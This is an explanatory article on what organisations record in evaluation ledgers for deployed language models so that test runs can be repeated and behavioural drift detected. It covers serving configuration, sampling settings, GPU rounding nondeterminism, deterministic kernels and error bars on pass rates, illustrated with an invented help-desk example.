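# Evaluation ledgers for deployed AI models: what to record so that results can be re-run and drift detected

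## What an evaluation record describes

An evaluation ledger is an organisation's dated record of how it tested a language model it has deployed. It lists the model, its numerical precision, the settings and tools used, the scores, the remaining risks and who accepted them. Each entry, called a run record, covers one run of a fixed set of tests, called the battery. The organisation runs the battery before it approves the model and again at intervals afterwards, and uses the ledger to compare later results with the first. Official guidance uses other names for much the same material. Under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance, which nine countries and the European Union drew up for outside evaluators, a tester keeps full logs along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every relevant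 setting.

A sentence like "model X scored 90%" does not identify an experiment, because the score also depends on how answers are extracted from the replies and how long the replies can be. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone may download), on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and saved the replies. Verma then applied three rules for extracting the final answer to the same saved text. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked a number from the middle of the working. In a separate experiment, Verma changed only the length limit on replies. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 93.18% with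 a limit of 1,024.

### From a request to a score

The example here and below uses an invented company and made-up figures. The company's help-desk assistant runs on an open-weight model, with weights stored at 8 bits on the company's own server, and has one tool, which searches the company's support pages. The battery has 1,000 items, each a customer's question with notes on what a good reply contains. The assistant passed 900 of them in the baseline run, on the day of approval.

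One test item reads: "You took two payments this month. Can I get one back?" The harness, the software that presents test items and collects the replies, sends this question to an endpoint, the address through which programs reach the model. The model name in the request may be a snapshot, a version that is supposed to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider may later point at a newer model.

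Before a request reaches the model, other software puts a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, ahead of the customer's question and wraps both in the template used in the model's training. Filters check the text for content the operator or provider wants to block. Routing software then picks the machine that will handle the request, and occasionally the model too. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, when the safety classifiers on Claude Opus 5 refuse a request on cybersecurity grounds, a customer can have the older Claude Opus 4.8 handle it instead. A tester who turns that option on may end up with replies labeled "Opus 5" that came from Opus 4.8.

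The next component is the inference engine, the program that loads the model's weights and computes with them. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produced and that hold what the model learned. The help desk stores each weight in 8 bits rather than the common 16. This reduction, called quantisation, saves memory and time but introduces rounding error. The engine splits the text into tokens and calculates how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. The sampler picks one, the engine adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Some models also write out working before they answer, and the reasoning-effort setting controls how much. OpenAI's interface has seven levels, from none to max, though not every model supports all of them.

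For the refund question, the model first writes a search query. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there to write a reply. The harness passes the reply to a grader, which can be a rule, a program or, at this company, a second language model with a written marking scheme. The grader returns pass or fail, and the score combines 1,000 of these verdicts.

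Every one of these layers needs a field in the run record. (A hash, in the table, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, so that anyone can check later whether the file is the same.)

| Layer | What the run record holds | Help desk, baseline run (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Provider, model name sent, model that answered, date | Own server, fixed revision, 1 September 2026 |
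| System prompt | Full text and template, with hashes | Prompt version 4 |
| Filters and routing | Which filters are on, any fallback model | One input filter, no fallback |
| Inference engine | Name, version, hardware | One engine at a fixed version, one graphics processor |
| Weights | Revision, file hash, quantisation method | 8-bit copy, hash on file |
| Sampler and limits | Temperature, top-p, seed, reasoning effort, length limit | 0.2, 0.9, 17, not applicable, 800 tokens |
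| Tools | Tool version, queries sent, results returned | Support-page search, index of 28 August |
| Harness | Code version, item list and order | Version 1.3, 1,000 items |
| Grader | Rule or model, its version, marking scheme | Judge model, scheme version 2 |
| Score | Verdict for each item, total | 900 passes |

### Temperature, top-p and seed

The sampler row takes a little arithmetic. The engine gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature $T$:

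$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant has written "Refunds take five" and has three candidates for the next word, with raw scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| business | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| calendar | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the most likely token. If the company's policy is five working days, "calendar" is a wrong answer, and with the same weights the assistant gives it in about 2% of replies at the lowest of these temperatures and about 19% at the highest. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so engines take the most likely token instead, which is called greedy decoding.

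With top-p at 0.9, the sampler draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. At $T = 1$, it keeps "working" and "business", which total 91%, rescales them to 73% and 27%, and drops "calendar". At $T = 2$, the same two total only 81%, so it keeps all three. The seed is the starting number for the random generator used in the draw. It fixes the sequence of draws, but replies can still differ between runs for other reasons, such as how a provider batches requests.

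Testers should also check that the settings they requested were applied. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p without returning an error. A run record that copied "temperature 0" from the request would be wrong, and testers could not tell from the replies.

### One model, two scores

An early public confusion about evaluation results involved LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta. It scored much lower on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, than in Meta's paper. The test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question and 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU on the same models. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6 with the original MMLU code, 63.7 with Stanford's HELM, and 48.8 with the harness from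 EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

The prompts differed in small ways. One lacked a line naming the subject, and another lacked the word "Question:". The scoring rules differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the largest, even when the model gave some other word a higher probability. HELM counted an answer as right only if the model produced the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Because the comparison changed the prompt and the scoring rule at once, it does not show how much of the fifteen-point difference came from each.

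The models' ranking also changed. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B on EleutherAI's harness but lost by more than six points on the other two programs. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher on EleutherAI's harness than elsewhere, so adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the leaderboard. Volunteers then rewrote the harness to match the original code, so "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" refers to two different tests, depending on the date. Hugging Face listed the exact code version of all three programs at the end of the post, and a reader would need those identifiers to repeat the work.

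LLaMA is not the only model whose published scores differ. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's Gemini, which scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's own paper and 65.22% when outside researchers tested it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the LLaMA figures as its example of two scores that can't be compared without knowing the harness, and its shared database of results keeps both scores as valid records.

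### Why a score moves

Suppose the help desk repeats its test battery in December and the assistant passes 878 items, down from 900 before. The assistant may not have changed, since sampled replies and some graders' verdicts vary from run to run. The company can measure this variation with null runs, which are repeats in which it makes no known changes. If three null runs in September gave 896, 903 and 899, then 878 looks unusually low, although three repeats are too few to set a firm limit.

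The test may have changed. In the LLaMA case, this explained the whole fifteen-point gap, since the weights and questions were the same. The help desk can check for it by running the December grader on the stored September replies, much as Verma scored frozen text under several rules. If only 880 of those replies now pass, the grader has become stricter and the assistant may be as good as it was. The company can run this check only if it kept the replies and not just the total.

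A result may also differ because the model changed. Here "model" includes the serving configuration, which is everything between the weights and the reply, because that is what customers use. New weights are the obvious cause, but a new inference engine may be enough. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine, and one model's GSM8K scores spanned 16.6 points. Behavioural drift is a change over time in what a deployed model does, beyond ordinary variation, and it is what most people hope to detect with a ledger.

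Two or all three of these can happen at once. When a score is unexpected, Verma advises comparing the two run records field by field, but warns that a difference between them is a starting point for investigation and does not yet establish the cause.

### Holding the weights and renting an endpoint

An organisation can fill in more of the record if it has its own copy of the model. The help desk does, so if it takes the trouble to copy the files, compute their hashes and freeze the engine, it can load the same setup two years from now. Verma points out that a label such as "INT4" (4-bit whole numbers) or "8-bit" does not identify a quantised model, because the method, the calibration data, the layers left at higher precision and the software all vary. Verma's own notes on one 4-bit model lacked the exact revision and the calibration data, so readers of Verma's book on careful record-keeping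 cannot reproduce that result exactly. The International Network adds that people who host a model themselves are at particular risk of serving a degraded version without noticing, because of a wrong template or a bug in the engine.

A customer who rents an endpoint sees a model name and the replies, and has to check the provider's documentation to learn whether the name always refers to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 denotes one fixed snapshot, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Customers can look up which model an alias currently stands for, using a function documented in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, and record the result. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the name chat-latest moved to a new model on 7 October and again on 24 November. Those entries call chat-latest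 a "snapshot", which is unhelpful because the name is meant to move between models.

Even with fixed weights, a deployed model's behaviour can change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, and that such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. The model names did not change, so run records from before and after the fix would show the same name but describe different products.

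Customers who rent access to a model also have fewer settings to record, since GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top-p, but they can rerun tests only until the provider shuts the model down. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, a dated snapshot, on 1 April 2027. After that, no customer can rerun a test on it, even with complete records.

Many arrangements fall between the two. Pape and colleagues sorted 200 inference engines by how much control the user has, and counted 121 that people host themselves, 51 managed platforms and 28 services that aggregate or route. If the help desk moved its open-weight model to a managed platform, the weights would still be public, but the help desk could no longer see parts of the serving configuration. Providers may serve the same model with different quantisation and text-length limits, so the International Network wants the record to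 name the provider and include whatever the evaluator knows about the set-up.

### What the ledger is for

People who keep evaluation records want different things from them. Some want exact replay, where someone else can send the same request and get the same text back, token for token. Others accept a statistical repeat, where a new run's results fall within the range that ordinary variation predicts, even if individual replies differ. Advocates of outside monitoring rely less on the settings file than on repeated tests of the endpoint to check whether the served model still behaves as it did. People concerned with accountability want the ledger to show who approved the model, on what evidence, and which residual risks (known risks that remain after safeguards) that person accepted.

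## The case for exact replay

If an organisation can replay its approval run exactly, even one differing token shows that something in the setup has changed. Engineers can then put the old components back one at a time until the difference disappears, as programmers do to trace faults in ordinary software. Verma recommends exact replay for this kind of fault-finding and for forensic audits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that regulated industries such as finance and healthcare must be able to reproduce a model's exact reply for an auditor.

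In the help desk example, again with invented figures, the company stored a second set of 1,000 replies in September, generated in a slower mode that makes repeats identical. In October it wants to know whether a new version of its inference engine is safe to install, so it sets up a spare machine with the same type of graphics processor (GPU). With the old engine, all 1,000 replies match the stored ones. With the new engine, 380 differ. The assistant still passes 897 items, which is within the range of the September null runs, so the score alone would have given the company no reason to investigate. An engineer then puts the old attention code (the part that relates each token to the earlier ones) into the new engine, and the differences disappear. The company now knows which component changed the replies, and it keeps the old engine in service while it reads the 380 differing pairs and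 decides whether to install the new one.

### Why temperature zero and a seed are not enough

Greedy decoding, at temperature zero, does not guarantee repeatable replies, even though the seed has no effect at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

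Above temperature zero, the same seed can produce a different token if the probabilities shift. In the refund example, top-p at $T = 1$ left only "working" and "business". Suppose the sampler picks "working" for any draw below its probability, 0.7311, and the seed produces a draw of 0.7309. If a small calculation error lowers the probability of "working" to 0.7307, the sampler picks "business" instead.

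These errors come from the way computers store numbers. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that has room for three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format can hold only 1,250, so part of the smaller number is lost. With a large enough gap between the two numbers, all of it is lost:

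$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A computer can get different answers for mathematically equal expressions, depending on which operation it does first. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because 0.1 is too small to change $10^{20}$, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1 because the two large numbers cancel first.

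Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format, where the problem appears with more ordinary numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the result rounds down to 1 both times.

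### What changes the order

Each number in a model's layer is typically a sum of thousands of products. If the computer always added them in the same order, it would make the same rounding errors every time, and the model would give the same reply to the same prompt.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads, since whichever part of the GPU finishes first adds its share first. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. It also points out that computing a reply usually involves no operation where the finishing order matters. The lab attributes the variation to batch size, and its evidence is better, because the replies it generated became identical once it removed the effect of batch size.

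A server saves time by processing several requests together as a batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core computes whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel, the small program that runs an operation on the GPU, splits each sum among several cores and adds the subtotals. The different grouping changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a customer cannot see and a settings file does not record.

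The order of addition also changes when an operator splits a model across several GPUs or moves it to another type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues ran an automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and it selected the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, it selected different settings for one shape in nine, because the leading candidates were so close in speed. An engine that runs such a search at start-up could therefore behave differently after a restart, even if no file has changed.

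Verma measured two more causes at temperature zero. Switching between two common attention implementations, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, changed the text of 52 to 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers to 256 mathematics problems. Repeating the test with the same implementation changed under 1% of answers, so ordinary variation cannot explain the gap. Turning on prefix caching, which stores intermediate results for opening text that many requests share, such as the help desk's system prompt, changed about 51% of answers in a similar test. Verma's test of batch size was less conclusive. One prompt gave a different reply in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128, and the difference did not return when Verma repeated the test. This shows that a batch can change a reply, but not how often that happens.

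### From a rounding error to a different reply

Most rounding errors have no visible effect, because the leading token is far more probable than the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the engine wrote "have" instead. After that, the two runs were continuing different texts, and every later token could differ.

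To see how often this happens, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They looked most closely at DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning. In BF16, more than 90% of its answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems were not identical across all 12 setups. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far smaller rounding errors, only 2.2% of its answers differed.

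The effect on scores was smaller and depended heavily on the number of problems in the test. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. People often quote this figure, but each problem on that test is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

Long replies have more chances to diverge. Cooper and colleagues write $p$ for the probability that a change of GPU flips any one token. If a reply has $L$ tokens, the probability that it changes somewhere is

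$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

They estimated $p$ from two measurements. The gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and changing the GPU typically moved that gap by 0.063 in BF16. Half of these shifts widen the gap, so they don't change which token leads. Together the figures suggest that very roughly two to five tokens in a thousand flip. If $p$ is 0.003, then 45% of 200-token replies change, and 95% of 1,000-token replies. Cooper and colleagues measured rates consistent with this. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different reply on at least one of three GPU types.

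Their data also show why better precision alone does not guarantee replay. For small gaps, the number of near-ties falls in proportion to the size of the gap. Arithmetic with a tenth of the error therefore gives a tenth of the flips, and only exact agreement brings them to zero.

### Making the order fixed

Thinking Machines Lab solved this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. The lab had to rewrite three operations that contain long sums. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, was the easiest. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, even when this leaves some cores idle, and the result is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.

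Attention is harder because the sum covers all the earlier text, and the GPU may need to split it to finish in reasonable time. An ordinary kernel divides the text evenly into as many pieces as will keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. That number changes with the load. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the GPU is doing.

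With these kernels, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical. The lab then timed 1,000 requests, each with a reply of about 100 tokens, on one GPU running Qwen3-8B. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source engine, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel brought that down to 42. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code, so the slowdown may be smaller now.

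The lab released the kernels with an example of a deterministic mode for vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source engine, based on the same work. The help desk could therefore get repeatable replies from existing software.

A company may not want to slow down every customer's request to make a few tests repeatable. Cooper and colleagues describe LLM-42, another team's system that lets the engine generate text at full speed and periodically checks it against a slower, deterministic calculation. If the two differ, the engine corrects the text. Only requests that need to be repeatable require this extra checking, so the help desk could use it for test items and for conversations that an auditor might ask about.

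Another approach is to reduce the rounding error. Yuan and colleagues found that full 32-bit inference takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between setups. Cooper and colleagues kept the 32-bit arithmetic and made the order of addition the same on every type of GPU. Eleven of 12 combinations of model and test produced no differences between GPU types. In the twelfth, one of 1,319 problems got a different reply, which they traced to attention code they had not rewritten. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

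### The run record in full

Fixed-order kernels remove some sources of variation, but the organisation still has to load the same software on suitable hardware. Verma's book has a detailed template for a run record. The table below shows it filled in for the help desk's replay set, with invented identifiers. Some rows repeat the baseline record in more detail.

| Field | What the record holds | Help desk (invented) |
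|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | Fixed revisions, never a movable label such as "main" | Revision 4e1c9a7 for both |
| Prompts | Template hash and the final text of every prompt | 1,000 prompts on file |
| Engine | Version and source-code commit | vLLM 0.23.0, commit 5d81f0e |
| Container digest | Hash of the packaged software environment | 41aa07c9… |
| Framework and driver | Versions of PyTorch, CUDA and the GPU driver | All three listed |
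| GPU topology | Model, number, and how the weights are divided | One L40S, undivided |
| Weight precision | Format, quantisation method, calibration data | 8-bit, calibration file on hand |
| Cache precision | Format of stored intermediate results | 16-bit |
| Attention and graph mode | Which implementation, which way of launching kernels | FlashAttention, graphs on |
| Prefix caching and speculative decoding | On or off, and what the cache held at the start | Both off |
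| Scheduler | Batch limits and the order of requests | At most 32 together, fixed order |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, seed, length limit | 0.2, 0.9, 17, 800 tokens |
| Raw files | Hashes of replies, logs and verdicts | 1,000 replies and verdicts |

The engine's entry needs a commit as well as a version number, because a company may run a build that falls between releases or contains its own patches. The container digest covers the libraries around the engine. The GPU driver has its own entry because it is normally installed on the host machine, outside the container. Topology matters because GPUs that share a model each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts.

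The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the engine does not recompute them for each new token. Its precision is set separately from that of the weights, so two setups with the same 8-bit weights can store these results at different precisions. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, which can change the shape of the calculation and therefore the rounding.

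The scheduler decides which requests share a batch. A label such as "continuous batching" does not show which batches occurred, so Verma advises logging arrivals and batches when exact replay matters. On a busy server, this log would be large and awkward to handle. Batch-invariant kernels let the help desk do without it, which may be the best practical reason to accept their slower speed.

Verma distinguishes this kind of record, which lets someone recreate the same conditions, from a "replay bundle". The bundle adds the prompts and outputs themselves, logs of batches and cache contents, the random generator's state and an image of the whole software environment. Verma does not promise that even the bundle will produce identical text. The template is only an illustration, and the book supplies no software to fill it in.

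Recording a setting takes almost no effort, but some settings that help with replay slow the system down. In one of Verma's benchmarks, turning off CUDA graphs, which launch a prepared sequence of kernels in one go, cut throughput by 38%. An organisation that only wants to know what it ran can leave the graphs on and record that they were on.

Verma's own work shows that comparing models on different engines can mislead. An early comparison across engines suggested that Qwen3.5-9B, which has a newer hybrid design, was faster than Qwen3-8B. When Verma ran both on vLLM 0.23, Qwen3-8B was between 2.7 and 5.2 times as fast, depending on text length. For another speed comparison, between vLLM and the Hugging Face library, Verma's surviving notes included the vLLM version but not the library's exact revision. Verma therefore limits the claim to the setups as they ran, and nobody can now check whether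 the revision affected the result.

It would also be sensible to store the probabilities of the top five tokens at each position. Cooper and colleagues used such records to examine the first token that differed between two replies. In BF16, the raw scores of the competing tokens there typically differed by 0.125, which is nearly a tie. If the help desk finds that a token with a large lead has changed, rounding is an unlikely cause, and the engineer should check the weights and the prompt first. In *What Broke & Why*, an earlier book on training runs, Verma (2026) similarly advises that when output changes after a speed-up, the first step is to measure how far the token probabilities have moved from those of a 16-bit run.

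### Rented endpoints, old hardware and other inputs

A customer who rents an endpoint can fill in very little of this table, since providers normally do not publish the engine commit, the driver or the batch sizes. The customer can still send the same prompt twice, but different replies show that something changed only if repeats are normally identical. One model gave 80 versions of a reply with no change to its weights or settings. On a rented endpoint, only the provider can use exact replay, and customers have to rely on the provider's account of what it found.

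Hardware is a problem even for an organisation that hosts its own model. The help desk's GPU will eventually fail or become too expensive to run, and its replacement may round numbers differently. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that a suitably designed engine could carry a replay over to a newer GPU. However, they tested determinism only on single GPUs of three NVIDIA types, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They consider exact agreement between different makers' chips an open problem. They also mention Hawkeye, which imitates the arithmetic of particular NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. It is far slower, but an auditor who needs to reproduce one disputed reply may be willing to wait.

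A company could also replay its tests perfectly in a mode its customers never use. If the help desk runs its tests in deterministic mode but serves customers in the faster default mode, the rounding will differ, and so will some of the replies. The help desk can serve everyone in deterministic mode and pay for the extra computing time, or it can use the replay set to find faults and test the default mode separately.

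Replay also covers only the recorded inputs. If the reply to "You took two payments this month. Can I get one back?" is the same in every replay, the company knows that this calculation has not changed, but not how the assistant would answer a customer who writes "I think I was charged twice". An exact replay also reproduces any mistake in the original reply. To estimate how well the assistant answers questions it has not seen, the company needs a sample of questions and an error bar.

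Many of the differences that replay detects are harmless. Verma compared answers with prefix caching on and off for three models, using five sets of 200 mathematics problems. The wording changed in 34 to 47% of cases, yet average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. A company that investigated every changed token would spend much of its time on wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. However, between 1% and 2% of all answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right, so these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Comparing results item by item identifies those answers, and the company can then decide whether any of them matter.

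Where replay is possible, it can separate causes that look the same in a score. Cooper and colleagues traced some differences between Llama 3.2's replies on different GPUs, which had seemed to come from the hardware, to the date. The model's chat template inserts the current date into the system prompt, and some of the runs had continued past midnight. In the worst case, this produced differences in 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. Once the researchers fixed the date and the order of addition, Llama's replies were identical on all three GPUs. A hash of each finished prompt would have revealed the problem, but a hash of the template would not, because the template file was the same on both days.

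## The case for a statistical repeat

An organisation that cannot reproduce its assistant's exact outputs can still check whether the assistant passes about as many test items as before. People who favour a statistical repeat treat a score as an estimate, like an opinion poll result. On this view, the record has to let someone else rerun the test and check whether the new score falls within a stated margin of error, but it does not have to specify the GPU driver or the batch in which each request was processed.

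### Error bars on a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines the items in a battery as a random draw from a much larger population of items that the tester might have used. The pass rate on the battery estimates the rate in that population, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss. For $n$ independent items and a pass rate $\hat p$,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

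The help desk's baseline run (all its figures here are invented) had 900 passes in 1,000 items, which gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 88.1% to 91.9%. With only 100 items and the same pass rate, the interval would run from 84.1% to 95.9%. Miller wants testers to print the number of items and the standard error beside every score, which would add two numbers to the help desk's run record.

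### Items, samples and whole runs

That standard error combines two kinds of luck. Some items are harder than others, so a different draw of 1,000 would have given a different score. And because replies are sampled, the assistant may pass an item today and fail it tomorrow. Miller separates the two. If $x_i$ is the pass rate that item $i$ would show over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single attempt around it, then

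$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, and warns that repeated runs on the same questions reveal only prediction noise. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeated runs would show no variation. But each model's score would have a standard deviation of about 5 across different draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two is no reason to prefer B.

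Null runs measure prediction noise, but item-level verdicts give a much better estimate of it than totals alone. The totals of the help desk's three September null runs have a standard deviation of 3.5 items, but with only three totals, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 22. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang found that an estimate from the run totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the item-level results. If the help desk compares its null runs item by item and finds that about 60 verdicts differ between any two, it can calculate that sampling noise gives the total a standard deviation of about 5.5 items, or 0.55 points.

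Whole runs can also differ for reasons that affect many items at once, such as a slow server or a grader that marks more strictly in one run than in another. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use with 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points at the runs' average score. Twenty-three runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the excess, but an obvious possible cause is that the grader writes a new marking scheme every time it runs.

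Scores on other tests vary less. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs of six setups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding agent gave an overall index with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, even though half of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

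Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make repeats agree, unless the assistant will run at that temperature. Suppose that on a true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero, every item with a chance above one half becomes a certain pass, and every item below it a certain fail. The prediction noise disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is no smaller than before, and the tester can no longer reduce it by averaging several answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang similarly found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

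### These items, or all items like them

The kind of noise to include in the margin of error depends on what the company wants the score to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them.

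Benchmark accuracy concerns only the items in the benchmark, so the choice of items adds no error. The help desk's margin is then about 1.1 points either way, all from prediction noise. For generalised accuracy, the margin is the 1.9 points calculated earlier. An engineer who has just replaced the inference engine can use the 1.1-point margin to check whether the same 1,000 items still pass at the same rate. A manager who wants to know how the assistant will handle next month's customers needs a margin of at least 1.9 points.

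According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of real models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalised accuracy. The simple formula's interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty. They tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but the method requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies. It also shows where inconsistency comes from. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. NIST reports that repeated answers to the same question were more consistent in the table set, but the questions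 in that set differed more from each other. A tester would fix the table set by looking at its hard questions and would learn more about the fallacy set by repeating it.

Generalised accuracy depends on what counts as "similar items". If the help desk's staff invented the 1,000 questions in the battery, the similar items are other questions that staff would invent. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, explains that larger item pools and tighter intervals reduce the error on the benchmark's own distribution but give no evidence about performance beyond it. The help desk would do better to draw its items at random from real customer questions and to record that it did.

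### The re-run, item by item

Suppose a later re-run gives 875 passes, so the rate has gone from 90.0% to 87.5%. If the company treats the two runs as separate samples, it adds their squared standard errors:

$$z = \frac{0.900 - 0.875}{\sqrt{0.0095^2 + 0.0105^2}} \approx 1.8$$

$z$ is the change divided by its standard error, and a change is conventionally called significant when $z$ is above 1.96 or below $-1.96$. By that convention, the drop could be due to chance.

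But both runs used the same items, and the comparison above ignores this. Most hard items are hard both times, so much of the luck in choosing them cancels. Here are the same two runs with each item's verdicts side by side:

| | Passed in re-run | Failed in re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed at baseline | 835 | 65 | 900 |
| Failed at baseline | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

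Only the 105 items whose verdict changed carry information about the difference. With $b$ items going from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the standard error of the paired difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 1.02 points for $b = 65$ and $c = 40$. The drop of 2.5 points is now about 2.4 standard errors, and a change that size would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, is simpler still. It divides $b - c$ by $\sqrt{b + c}$ and also gives 2.4.

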